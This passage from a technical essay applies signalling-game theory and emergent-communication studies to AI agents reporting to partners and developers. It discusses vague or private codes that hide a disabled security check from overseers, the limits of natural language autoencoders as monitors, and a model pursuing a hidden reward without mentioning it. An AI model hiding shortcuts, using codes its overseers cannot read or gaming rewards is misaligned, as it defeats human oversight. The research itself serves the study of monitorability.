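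Plans are also worth announcing only where they affect the partner. If the two agents edit separate files that don't interact, A doesn't need to explain what it intends to do in its own. Plans do affect the partner in Farrell and Rabin's example, where two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, want to eat together and can choose among four restaurants. If Susan names one of the good ones, Roberto can believe her because she wants him to think she is going there only if she is, and because she wants to follow through once he believes her. With identical payoffs, the first reason always holds, because B's best reply to A's true plan is also the reply A wants. The second can fail if the announced plan was a poor one.

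### Codes with only a few messages

A may have only a few messages to choose from, for example if it reports through a form with a fixed set of status labels. With k messages, the best code divides the range of θ into k equal intervals, because making two unequal neighbours equal always lowers the remaining variance. That variance is then

k × (1/k)³/12 = 1/(12k²)

This code is an equilibrium at b = 0, since it is the best the team can do with k messages.

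With identical payoffs, four messages leave a variance of 0.0052. The four-interval equilibrium at b = 0.04 leaves 0.0132, because the bias makes the intervals so unequal. Three equal intervals would leave only 0.0093. An outsider who knew the code could in principle tell from the interval lengths why the messages are vague. A shortage of messages gives equal intervals, while a constant bias gives intervals that lengthen in one direction. This works only if all states are equally likely.

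When messages are limited, disclosing a shortcut that B can't use leaves fewer messages for reporting θ. Suppose A has four messages and must separate clean jobs from the one in ten with a shortcut. A does best by using three messages for clean jobs and one for jobs with a shortcut. This leaves a variance of 0.9/108 + 0.1/12 = 0.0167, more than three times the 0.0052 that A could achieve by ignoring the shortcut.

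*Voronoi Languages* (Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel, 2009) studies efficient codes when the state has several dimensions and there are few words. Each word stands for a typical case, and the sender picks the word whose typical case is nearest to the actual state. With squared losses, the typical case is the average of the states the word covers. Each word then covers a convex region, so if it covers two states, it also covers every state on the straight line between them. An efficient code therefore never uses one word for both ends of a range and another for the middle.

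A code can meet these conditions and still be inferior to another. Suppose the login system has two modules, with up to 1 unit of work remaining on the first and up to 0.9 on the second, and all combinations are equally likely. A has two words. It can use them to say whether the first module has more or less than half its maximum work remaining, which leaves a total variance of 0.088 across the two modules. Or it can use them to report on the second module in the same way, which leaves 0.100. Jäger and colleagues' analysis implies that the agents can't improve on the second code by making small changes to their strategies, even together. Farrell's argument doesn't help either, because A has no unused word for a new claim.

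If some states are more common than others, the best code has precise words for the common ones and vague words for the rare ones. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007) prove this in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, using a model in which a salesman hears a customer's problem and passes it on to an engineer. The two share the same goal but can learn only a limited number of words. The more problems a word covers, the longer the engineer takes to find the right one.

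For example, suppose A's code has exactly one of three problems: a merge conflict in 60% of jobs, an outdated library in 20% and a disabled security check in 20%. A can send one of two messages, and B must look into every problem that the message covers. If the merge conflict has its own message, B looks into 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 problems on average. If the disabled check has its own message instead, the average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. The team therefore does better when a general message, such as "needs some cleanup", covers both the disabled check and the outdated library. In this model, a vague message does no harm beyond the extra time B spends on diagnosis. If the team lost enough whenever B was slow to find a disabled check, it would be best to give that problem its own message, but a loss that fell only on the developer would make no difference.

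## What reinforcement learning finds in these games

Reinforcement learning makes an agent repeat whatever has earned a good score. Whether A and B end up with exact reports, a coarse code or babbling therefore depends on how the algorithm updates their strategies.

### How a learner leaves babbling

Calvano and colleagues study a sender that uses Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement-learning algorithms. In the coding example, A would keep a table with a row for each possible amount of remaining work and a column for each message. Each entry is A's estimate of the reward it will get if it sends that message in that state. After every job, A adjusts the entry it has just used:

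new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The learning rate α is small, 0.05 in the main simulations, so one lucky job changes A's estimate only slightly. A mostly sends the message with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others (exploration), because it can't learn the value of a message it never sends. B doesn't need to learn in the basic model because it always knows how A currently uses its messages. It commits the average amount of work that A's message implies.

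Suppose θ can take 21 values (0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1) and A starts out babbling, sending each of 21 messages equally often in every state. B commits 0.5 whatever it reads. Now suppose that A, by chance, starts sending one message, "blue", twice as often as before when θ is 0.9. B's best reply to "blue" rises from 0.5 to 0.518. In state 0.9, A's loss after "blue" falls from 0.16 to 0.146, so its estimate of the payoff from "blue" rises and it sends "blue" more often. In state 0.1, A's loss after "blue" rises from 0.16 to 0.175, so it sends "blue" less often. Both changes raise the average θ after "blue", B raises its effort again, and eventually "blue" means that a lot of work remains.

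Babbling is still an equilibrium of this game, but B adjusts its response to every change in A's habits, so a small accidental change grows instead of dying out.

Calvano and colleagues' model has only one private fact, the state. The same mechanism would not reinforce a signal about a shortcut that B can't act on. If A happened to send "blue" more often after switching off the security check, neither B's best effort nor the reward would change, so the link between the shortcut and the message would grow or shrink only by chance.

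### What learning guarantees when payoffs are identical

At b = 0, Calvano and colleagues prove that if A's strategy settles down and little exploration remains in the end, it settles very close to an equilibrium. They also show that the equilibria A can settle on are those that meet three conditions.

If A uses a message in two states, A must also use it in every state between them. The code with one message for states 0 and 1 and another for all other states fails this condition. Both messages lead to the same effort, so A's estimates for them are equal, and A sends both equally often in every state. The code turns into babbling, which then breaks down.

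A must have a message that it sends only in the middle state, 1/2. If A sends a message only when it explores, B learns nothing about θ from it and chooses 1/2. That choice is exactly right when θ is 1/2, so A learns to send the message in that state.

Each message covers a group of states, and neighbouring groups can differ in size by at most one. Suppose the first message covers 0.75 and 0.80, and the second covers the four states from 0.85 to 1. B commits an effort of 0.775 after the first message and 0.925 after the second. In state 0.85 both efforts are off by 0.075, so A's estimates for the two messages are tied and it starts to use both there. This raises B's reply to the first message towards 0.85 and moves its reply to the second further away. A then prefers the first message in that state, and the two groups end up with three states each.

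Together, these conditions guarantee that the messages are informative enough to remove a minimum share of the variance. With K states, that minimum is 1 minus a term proportional to 1/K, which comes to 98% with 21 states. The bound is tight, because A can end up exactly at this minimum from some starting points.

In the worst code that the conditions allow for 21 states, the middle state has its own message, and the groups on each side of it contain one, two, three and four states. This code removes 98% of the variance but carries only 68% of the bits needed to identify the state. B gets almost all the information it can use, but the developer can't tell a finished job from one with 15% of the work left, because the states 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 share a message.

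Calvano and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations from each of two starting points, and all of them converged. When A began by babbling, its final messages removed between 0.980 and 0.995 of the variance, with a median of 0.986. When A began with exact reports, its final messages removed between 0.985 and 0.997, with a median of 0.995. No run from either starting point ended with exact reports.

### Why exploration blurs the ends of the range

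It may seem odd that A abandons exact reports, which are the best equilibrium for both agents. The reason is that B has to allow for A's exploration. If A picks its message at random in a fraction ε of jobs and reports exactly in the rest, B's best reply to the message for state *x* is

(1 − ε)x + ε/2

With ε = 0.2, the message for 0.9 leads B to commit only 0.82, while the message for 1 leads it to commit 0.9. A therefore does better to send the message for 1 when the state is 0.9, and the message for 0.95 when the state is 0.85. In states well away from the middle, A uses the message for a more extreme state. At the ends of the range there are no more extreme messages left, so several states share the same message. On the 21-state grid, A starts to gain from exaggerating once it sends random messages in about 5% of jobs.

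In the simulations, A explores a lot at first, but by the end it sends only about one message in a thousand purely at random. Exact reports would be stable by then, but A stays with the coarser code it learned while exploring because that code is stable too. If exploration declines very slowly, A nearly always switches from the coarser code to exact reports.

Calvano and colleagues compare their results with two earlier ones from evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through populations. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small group of players with a different strategy can't spread. Karl Wärneryd showed in 1993 that if partners have identical preferences and never randomise, the equilibria that pass a weak test of evolutionary stability are fully informative. Christina Pawlowitsch showed in 2008 that a population can get stuck with an inferior language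 if players may randomise.

An example with three equally likely states shows how this can happen. Both players get 1 if the receiver names the right state. The sender says "red" in states 1 and 2, and picks "green" or "amber" at random in state 3. The receiver guesses between 1 and 2 after "red" and answers 3 otherwise, so the pair succeeds two thirds of the time. They would always succeed if they used "amber" only for state 2, but neither player can gain by switching alone, because the receiver still takes "amber" to mean 3 and the sender still uses it for 3. If the sender never randomised, it would use only one word for state 3, and the other could take on a new meaning.

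### With a bias, the code keeps changing

However, Calvano and colleagues prove that when A wants more effort than B does, and b exceeds half the gap between neighbouring states (0.025 with 21 states), no equilibrium is stable. A could only settle near an equilibrium, so it never settles.

With a bias of this size, A must use the same message for several states in any equilibrium, because if it reported each state exactly, it would always switch to the message for a higher state. This leaves fewer groups of states than messages, so A either leaves some messages unused or uses several interchangeably for one group.

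If some messages go unused, A still sends them occasionally while exploring, equally often in every state. B therefore replies to them with 1/2, which is what A wants when θ is 1/2 − b. At b = 0.1, for example, B commits either 0.15 or 0.65 in the best equilibrium of the continuous model. When θ is 0.4, A wants 0.5, so it does better by sending an unused message than either of the messages in use, and the equilibrium breaks down. This problem doesn't arise in Crawford and Sobel's theory, because B can interpret an unused message in whatever way keeps A from sending it. If A instead uses several messages interchangeably for a group of states, an accidental link between one of them and the higher states in the group grows just as it does under babbling, and the group splits.

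In simulations at b = 0.1 and b = 0.2, every run ended in a cycle. For high states, A uses one or a few messages, each covering a group of states. Below a cutoff, A's messages reveal the state almost exactly, but their meanings keep shifting. In each state, A learns to send a message that belongs to a higher state, because B responds with more effort. Eventually A stops using the message that once meant the lowest state, except when it explores, and B comes to answer that message with effort close to 1/2. A then starts using it for states near the middle, and the cycle continues.

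These unstable codes are more informative than the best equilibrium, and both agents get higher payoffs on average. Garrido-Merchán states that an informative code can't survive training unless it is an equilibrium. That is true of each code in the cycle, but the messages remain informative as one code replaces another. Crawford and Sobel's formulas therefore limit only what agents can convey in equilibrium, and agents that are still learning may convey more.

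This result depends on B always knowing A's current code. Calvano and colleagues extend their theorems to a B that has to learn the code, as long as B learns much faster than A. They conjecture that a slower B would make the messages less informative, and that communication might even collapse into babbling. A developer relying on an outdated version of the code would also misread the messages.

The best exploration schedule depends on the bias too. A very slow decline in exploration leads to exact reports at b = 0, but with a bias it steadily lowers A's payoff. Someone who doesn't know whether the agents' interests are aligned can't pick a schedule that is best in both cases.

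### When both agents learn

*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) uses urns to describe how two learners can develop a shared code. The sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls that stand for messages, and the receiver has an urn for each message, filled with balls that stand for actions. Each draws a ball to choose what to do. If they succeed, each adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn, which makes that choice more likely next time.

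Condorelli and Furlan simulate two learners that use estimates instead of urns. The game has six states, six messages and eleven possible efforts, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A keeps a table with an estimate for each pair of state and message, B keeps one for each pair of message and effort, and each updates its own table from its own reward. Exploration declines steadily towards zero. They run the simulation 1,000 times at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5.

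Every run converged, usually within a million rounds, and most reached an exact equilibrium. Most of those that didn't had a bias near 0.1, where exact reporting stops being an equilibrium, or near 0.3, where babbling becomes the only one. Even there, an agent could have gained at most about 0.00085 on average by changing its strategy.

The messages became less informative as the bias grew. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative, and they shifted to the second as A became nearly indifferent between the two. Babbling appeared only where no other equilibrium existed.

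Exact reporting is an equilibrium when the bias is below 0.1, but the agents reported exactly only when it was close to zero. By about 0.05, they had moved to the best equilibrium available just above 0.1. In that equilibrium, state 0 has its own message, states 0.2 and 0.4 share one, and states 0.6, 0.8 and 1 share another. These messages remove 86% of the variance in the state but carry only 56% of the information about it. A developer therefore can't assume that agents will report exactly just because exact reporting is an equilibrium.

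Condorelli and Furlan found similar patterns with three or nine states and with other loss functions. Longer exploration brought the agents closer to the best equilibrium. With only three messages, they tended to find the most informative equilibrium that three messages allow. Oddly, when low states were more common than high ones, B earned less than it would have under babbling and A earned more. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, though they suspect that B may have had several equally good actions to choose from.

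Earlier theory also favours informative equilibria when interests differ. Blume, Kim and Sobel showed in 1993 that if Crawford and Sobel's game has an evolutionarily stable outcome, that outcome is the game's most informative equilibrium.

Learning doesn't always work this well, even when agents have identical payoffs. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents each choose a bold, moderate or cautious action. Both get 10 if both are bold, 6 if both are moderate and 4 if both are cautious. If one is bold and the other moderate, both get −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. While its partner still acts at random, an agent's expected payoff is −3.33 from the bold action, −4.67 from the moderate one and 1.33 from the cautious one. Both therefore learn to be cautious and keep getting 4. Early misunderstandings lower payoffs much less under squared loss, which may be part of why Condorelli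 and Furlan's agents did so well. Agents that can wreck each other's work may be closer to Garrido-Merchán's example.

### Why the two sets of simulations disagree

Condorelli and Furlan's agents converge at every bias, while Calvano and colleagues' sender cycles forever, even though the games and learning rules are very similar. One likely reason is that exploration fades in Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, so A stops trying unused messages. If B's last reply to such a message was unattractive, A has no reason to go back to it. In Calvano and colleagues' model, some exploration always remains, which keeps B's reply to unused messages near 1/2 and keeps giving A a reason to use them.

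B's behaviour also differs. Calvano and colleagues' B adapts at once whenever A changes its code, so an exaggeration quickly stops working and A moves on to another message. When B instead learns from its own rewards, it adapts gradually, which may give both agents time to settle. In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, most agents were playing best replies to each other by the time exploration ended, so they didn't converge merely because they had stopped exploring.

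The type of equilibrium also seems to matter. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, study games in which a sender with private information chooses a signal and a receiver responds. They tested several learning algorithms, including PPO, which developers also use to train language models. Standard algorithms reliably reached only strict equilibria, in which either side would lose by changing its strategy. Babbling isn't strict, because A loses nothing by sending a different message. The same is true of any equilibrium in which A uses two messages interchangeably. Some of Condorelli and Furlan's runs did end in equilibria of that kind, but fading exploration may have fixed strategies that would otherwise have kept changing.

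Some developers train the sender against a receiver that doesn't adapt. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), one language model learns to persuade another whose parameters stay fixed. If B always took A's figures at face value, A would overstate the true state by b, and a developer who knew b could subtract it. Near the top of the range, however, A would report 1 in every state, so the developer couldn't recover the true state.

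Such a correction is impossible if A wants the same reaction in every state. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) gives an example in which a network learns to rate other agents' reputations, and its opponents act on reputations without questioning them. In every variant, the network learns to give the top rating regardless of behaviour, so its ratings carry no information.

### From tables to neural networks

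Early experiments with neural networks gave a more pessimistic picture of agents with different interests. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two networks divide a pool of items that each valued differently. The agents took turns making proposals and could also exchange strings of initially meaningless symbols. When they shared a reward, the symbols helped them reach 99% of the highest possible joint reward, compared with 95% when they couldn't communicate. When each agent was rewarded only for its own items, they reached 75% with the symbols and 77% without communication, and most messages were a single symbol repeated.

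Cao and colleagues also trained a classifier to recover the agents' private values from their messages. When the agents shared a reward, the classifier was right 81% of the time about the agent that moved second but only 26% of the time about the agent that moved first, compared with 20% for guessing. The second agent had become the speaker and the first had become the listener, which was enough to solve the task. A developer reading their messages would have learned very little about the listener's private values.

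They took the selfish agents' failure as support for Crawford and Sobel's theory, but that theory rules out informative messages only when the conflict of interest is large. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) review this work in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* and mention similar failures in games where agents can exploit one another over many steps.

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, varied the conflict of interest directly. Their sender sees a target on a circle and sends one symbol, and the receiver then picks a point. The receiver's own target lies a fixed angle away from the sender's. Each agent's loss is the angle between the chosen point and its own target, which averages 90° if the receiver learns nothing. Two small networks communicated well when their targets coincided and less well as the targets moved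 apart. From 120° the symbols carried negligible information, and at 180°, where the agents' interests were completely opposed, they stopped communicating.

The networks usually didn't settle on one strategy, although their losses stayed fairly steady. Both sides were learning, as in Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, so a learning receiver doesn't guarantee convergence. The sender drew its symbols at random from a learned distribution throughout training, which fits the idea that continued exploration keeps codes changing. But the game and the learning method also differed from those simulations.

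Noukhovitch and colleagues also let the sender transmit any number instead of one of a fixed set of symbols. At 120° and 150°, the receiver often found its own target almost perfectly, while the sender did worse than it would have without communication. They call this manipulation by the receiver. The sender revealed information against its own interest, which shows that an agent's messages during training can reveal more than its incentives would suggest.

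Noukhovitch and colleagues then returned to the negotiation game but couldn't reproduce Cao and colleagues' result for selfish agents with the symbol channel, even after working with the original authors. In their version, the agent that moved first took nearly everything, just as it did without communication. To find out why, they gave each agent a simple way to show or hide parts of its actual proposal. The second agent showed its proposals, while the first hid them. The selfish agents had failed to communicate because the first was already winning and had nothing to gain from a real negotiation. When the researchers changed the rules so that silence was bad for both agents, the agents learned to communicate through the symbols.

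### Language-model agents

Larger networks make the learning problem harder. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) notes that the reward for a task is a sparse and noisy guide to which messages helped. Agents therefore need a lot of experience to develop a useful code, and the code often breaks easily. Condorelli and Furlan's learners commonly needed hundreds of thousands of rounds for a game with six states. A team of agents working on long software tasks would get far less practice with any one kind of message.

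The starting point therefore matters more. Agents built on language models begin with words that already have meanings, so they don't first have to learn to stop babbling. Calvano and colleagues found that a small penalty for departing from a natural vocabulary was enough to make learning agents settle on that vocabulary. An ordinary task reward doesn't include such a penalty.

Some developers deliberately let agents work out their own signalling code. *MetaResearcher* (2026) describes three language-model agents that research questions together and develop the form and content of their messages during training. Each agent gets a reward for its own role as well as a share in the team's success, so the theory of identical payoffs applies only approximately. If a role reward favours a particular reaction from a partner, it can create a bias much like the bonus for early delivery in the coding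 example, and the agents' messages may then be coarse or keep changing their meaning.

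## Whether an outsider can decode the messages

Agents A and B can understand each other perfectly in a code that means nothing to the developer, because their reward doesn't depend on whether anyone else can read it.

### Relabelling the messages

Suppose a rule σ replaces each message in a code with another, never turning two messages into the same one. If A sends σ(m) wherever it used to send m, and B responds to σ(m) as it used to respond to m, B commits the same effort as before in every state. The reward, the mutual information and the share of variance removed therefore stay the same. This holds at any bias, so every informative equilibrium has relabelled copies that are just as good for both agents.

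With six states and six messages, the agents can report the state exactly using any of 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 codes. All of them earn the maximum reward, so the developer can't tell from the team's score which one the agents are using. If all 720 were equally likely, a developer who took the words at face value would on average read one message in six correctly, the same as by guessing. With 265 of the codes, the developer would misread every message.

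The log doesn't identify the code either if all states are equally likely, because each message then appears equally often under every code. If some states are more common and the developer knows how common, message frequencies give clues, as letter frequencies do in breaking a cipher. B's behaviour helps more. If B always commits 0.4 after "swordfish", then "swordfish" means that 40% of the work remains. But B's behaviour reveals only the information B acts on. If A had two words for 0.4 and used one of them only after taking a shortcut, B would respond to both in the same way.

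In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves a version of this result for two language models, one that describes data in words and another that rebuilds the data from those words. Any score based only on how accurately the data are rebuilt is the same for every relabelling. But how much a person learns from the words depends on whether that person reads them as the second model does, so even a high score can't guarantee that the descriptions are understandable.

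### What ties messages to ordinary meanings

Developers can narrow the possible codes by training A on examples that pair known states with the right messages. One example cuts the 720 codes to 120, a second cuts them to 24, and five leave only one.

A small penalty, *c*, each time A uses a word in an unusual sense also favours one code over the rest. The ordinary code is then strictly the best for the team, but all 720 codes are still equilibria as long as *c* is below 0.04. If A alone switched to the ordinary word, B would misread it by at least one step of 0.2, and the reward would fall by at least 0.04.

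The choice among them then depends on how the agents learn. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, a small penalty was enough to make the agents settle on the natural vocabulary. This is probably because messages earn almost the same reward while the agents are babbling, so even a tiny penalty can decide which word comes to stand for which state. The same penalty might not make agents switch to the natural vocabulary once they have settled on another code, which is a reason to apply it from the start of training.

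Calvano and colleagues got the same result when some receivers always took messages at face value. The more a code misleads these literal receivers, the fewer of them are needed before A gains by abandoning the code. Suppose some of A's partners are literal and the rest know its code. If the code swaps the words for 0.4 and 0.6, A gains by returning to the ordinary meanings on its own only if more than half of its partners are literal. In a second code, every word stands for the state one step below its ordinary meaning, and "0" stands for 1. When all the work remains, A has to say "0", which literal partners take to mean that none remains. Saying "1" instead would mislead the other partners by only one step, so A gains by abandoning this code once about 4% of its partners are literal.

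The natural vocabulary doesn't make the reports exact or stable, because the learning patterns in Calvano and colleagues' simulations were otherwise unchanged.

For language models, developers often use a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's text becomes less likely under an earlier version of the model. This keeps an agent's text close to what the earlier version would have written in the same situation, which preserves that version's word meanings and also its mistakes.

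### When nobody can supply the examples

Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small neural networks on observations paired with descriptions while the networks also learned their task. In one task, four agents hunt two prey on a grid and can see only nearby squares. A hand-written program generates the correct description of what an agent sees, such as "Prey North", and the agents learn to write and understand these descriptions. When the researchers inserted their own messages, the agents generally became more likely to move in the direction named.

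The method works because the program has access to whatever the agent is supposed to describe. A developer could do something similar for the work remaining on the login system by deleting a known portion of a finished version and asking A to continue. Shortcuts are harder because somebody has to inspect the code to find them. There may be no independent record to pair with A's messages about its confidence, its plan, or whether it thinks the shortcut is safe.

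Examples about other things don't fill this gap by themselves. Suppose four of A's six messages describe the work remaining and the other two mean "I think this is safe" and "I have doubts". Examples can fix the first four meanings, but two codes would still fit them, because the meanings of the last two messages could be swapped. With three such messages, six codes would fit. A developer who reads "I have doubts" in the usual way assumes that A uses words about itself as people do. A's training on human writing makes this plausible, but the paired examples can't confirm it.

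The general problem is getting a model to reveal what it knows when nobody can check the answer, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Denamganaï points out that any experiment that labels statements about a model's internal state as true or false must either solve this problem or assume it away. Denamganaï's main experiment avoids the problem by testing only statements that readers can check against a conversation.

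### Codes that work only between partners

Early evidence that trained agents develop private codes came from Hanabi, a cooperative card game with one shared score. Players see everyone's cards except their own, which they learn about from hints that name a colour or a number. Around 2020, researchers trained agents through self-play, in which an agent practises only with copies of itself. The agents scored close to the maximum with their usual partners but often did very badly with agents from another run of the same algorithm. They had given the hints extra meanings. For example, a hint about red might tell a partner to discard a particular card, but agents from another run could use blue for this, since the rules treat all colours alike. A later method, Off-Belief Learning, trains agents to rely only on the literal information in a signal, so they can cooperate with partners they have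 never met.

Toquebiau and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. They assembled hunting teams from one, two, three or four separate training runs. Agents that had invented their own signals did clearly worse in mixed teams, while agents that never communicated were almost unaffected. Agents that had learned the common language also did somewhat worse, but they still performed best in every combination. Part of the loss may come from different habits of movement, which the experiment couldn't separate from misunderstandings.

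Linking messages only weakly to language may not help agents work in mixed teams. In one of the study's comparison methods, agents sent lists of numbers that training pushed towards a language model's numerical representation of the correct description. Their performance in mixed teams fell about as much as that of agents whose signals had no connection to language.

Developers can also affect how easy a code is for others to learn. Rita, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, studied pairs of networks in which a speaker describes an object and a listener reconstructs it. They showed that the pair's loss splits into two parts:

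loss = H(X | M) + E[KL(ideal reading ‖ listener's reading)]

Here X is the object and M the message. The first part is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader who knows the speaker's code. The second measures how far the actual listener's interpretation is from that ideal. The speaker can reduce this gap, and so earn more reward, by adapting to the listener's peculiarities.

The objects had six attributes with ten possible values each, which makes a million combinations, and the networks trained on 4,000 of them. The speaker's messages soon identified almost every object uniquely, including objects it had never seen in training. But the listener, which had helped to create this code, became worse at interpreting messages about new objects even as it improved on familiar ones.

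Rita and colleagues then trained a new listener on the messages for the 4,000 familiar objects, like an outsider given messages paired with their meanings. It recovered 58% of the attributes of new objects, compared with 10% for guessing. The outsider recovered 95% when the speaker had instead faced a freshly trained listener after each of its updates, with that listener's training stopped before it overfitted. This speaker had to use a code that newcomers could learn, and it was more likely to give similar objects similar messages. Constantly replacing the listener takes a lot of computation, but standard methods for limiting overfitting in the listener raised the figure to 87%.

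Unlike these networks, some agents start with human language. They can still drift away from it, as in the experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela, because two agents lose nothing if they change their usage together. A developer would find a gradual change in what fluent sentences mean much harder to notice than garbled text.

### Natural language autoencoders

Some of the best evidence on whether people can read messages between jointly trained language models comes from natural language autoencoders. An activation is a list of numbers that a language model computes while processing text, and people can't read it directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic train one model, the verbalizer, to describe an activation in words, and a second, the reconstructor, to rebuild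 the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study.

The reward is minus the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. This is the same as the reward in the coding example, with the activation as the state, the description as the message and the reconstruction as the partner's action. The two models have the same objective, so there is no bias. The people reading the descriptions are in the developer's position. But the verbalizer describes another model's activations, so its messages aren't self-reports.

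Training has two stages. In the first, another language model summarises many text passages, and the researchers pair each summary with the activation at the end of its passage. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This gives the pair an initial code in English, which accounts for about 30–40% of the variance in the activations. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours those that lead to better reconstructions, with a KL penalty for drifting. The reconstructor also learns to rebuild the activation from the new descriptions. The share of variance accounted for rises to 60–80%.

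In early experiments without the initial examples, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though the reconstructions improved. With the examples, the descriptions remained readable, although the writing steadily worsened during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce a hidden code, but they haven't seen this happen.

The researchers looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, and the drop in quality didn't grow during training, so the pair wasn't relying much on exact wording. A developer could alter A's messages in the same ways before B reads them. But this test can miss a code that swaps one concept for another. If "finished" meant "untouched" to both agents, B might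 also read "completed" as "untouched", and paraphrasing wouldn't disrupt the code.

The descriptions have been useful in practice. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it began to answer in Russian. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with answers in the original language.

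However, many specific statements in the descriptions are false, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they didn't become more accurate with training. They therefore advise looking for recurring themes and checking individual claims by other means. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that, for the Opus 4.6 version, 64% of claims about a passage's general theme were plausible, compared with 24% of claims about details.

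Zhang and Turner also tested how well the reward keeps descriptions true. They trained two autoencoders on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary summaries and the other from deliberately false ones. After training, the two autoencoders removed almost the same share of the variance, 70% and 68%, but a language model rated 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second one's. Before reinforcement learning, 21% of the first one's claims were plausible, so the training had made it less truthful.

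This isn't an exact relabelling, because the false summaries often quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word helps the reconstructor a lot. The reconstructor may also have learned which false statements tend to go with which activations. Either way, the partner could use the messages well even though a person who believed them would usually be wrong.

In another of their experiments, the initial descriptions all ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed it from every description within 100 rounds of updates. The sentence took up space in descriptions with a length limit, and because it never varied, it gave the reconstructor no information. Training would also tend to remove a true statement about a shortcut if the partner had no use for it.

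### Can a reader tell true accounts from false ones?

Denamganaï directly tested what a reader can learn from the descriptions, using public autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For 96 real conversations with Qwen and 93 with Gemma, a language model wrote short, true accounts of aspects such as the topic or the user's requests. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. A reader had to pick the true account using either the autoencoder's description or the conversation itself.

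Some false accounts look suspicious even without evidence, so Denamganaï also tested each reader with the description of an unrelated conversation. The baseline is the average share of false accounts that the reader ranked below the true one in this test. The result is the fraction of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that the reader closes when given the correct description. For example, a language model reading Qwen's descriptions scored 0.615 against a baseline of 0.563, which closes 12% of the gap.

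The table gives the results for Qwen. For the last column, Denamganaï reworded the true account so that readers couldn't recognise it by its phrasing.

| Reader and evidence | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the conversation | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model reading the description | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen's own reconstructor reading the description | 17.8% | 2.0% |
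| Gemma's reconstructor reading the description | 18.1% | 7.3% |

Readers who had the conversation could tell true accounts from false ones in nearly every case, partly because Denamganaï kept only false accounts that another model could reject by reading the conversation. The descriptions helped very little. The reconstructors' gains mostly vanished after rewording, so they had been responding more to phrasing than to whether the claims were true. A language model reading Gemma's descriptions did better, closing about 25% of the gap. Readers found it much easier to tell which of several conversations a description came from. In that test, the language model and the reconstructors closed 58–74% of the gap for Qwen.

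Denamganaï attributes the difference to the training objective. The verbalizer never has to help anyone reject a similar but false account, so it can earn a good reward by conveying the gist.

A private code could also have explained the weak results, and swapping the reconstructors tests for this. Gemma's reconstructor did about as well on Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own reconstructor did, even though it had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer. But on Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than Qwen's, which suggests that the Gemma pair shared some conventions. That advantage reversed when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts, for unclear reasons. Private conventions can't be the main cause of the weak results, since both pairs' descriptions failed to separate true accounts from false ones.

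A second experiment concerned whether a hint had caused a model's answer, which the conversation doesn't reveal. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. In some cases the hint changed the model's answer, and in others it named the answer the model would have given anyway. Denamganaï could tell these cases apart by asking the same question without the hint. Knowing whether a hint caused an answer is much closer to what a developer wants from a self-report than knowing the topic of a conversation.

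A simple classifier could partly detect the hint's influence in the activations. Given a random case where the hint had changed the answer and a random case where it hadn't, it would rank them correctly 72–73% of the time for Qwen and 76–87% for Gemma, depending on the set of questions. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and readers of the descriptions closed at most 8% of the gap. Mentioning the hint may have improved the reconstruction too little to justify the space.

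These are small models with one autoencoder each, and Denamganaï read the descriptions at only one point in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with Opus 4.6 in a similar situation. They asked it for an odd number after a prompt revealing that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the reconstructor to alter the model's activations to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. The descriptions had therefore included something that influenced the answer, but Denamganaï's results show that a developer can't rule out a hidden influence just because the descriptions don't mention it.

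## Whether an agent can report its own state accurately

Crawford and Sobel's model takes for granted that the sender knows the state. An AI agent may not know its own. It might switch off a security check without realising that this weakens the code, or lose track of the change over a long task. It has only an internal signal that matches the facts imperfectly. If its message depends on the facts only through that signal, then

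I(shortcut; message) ≤ I(shortcut; signal)

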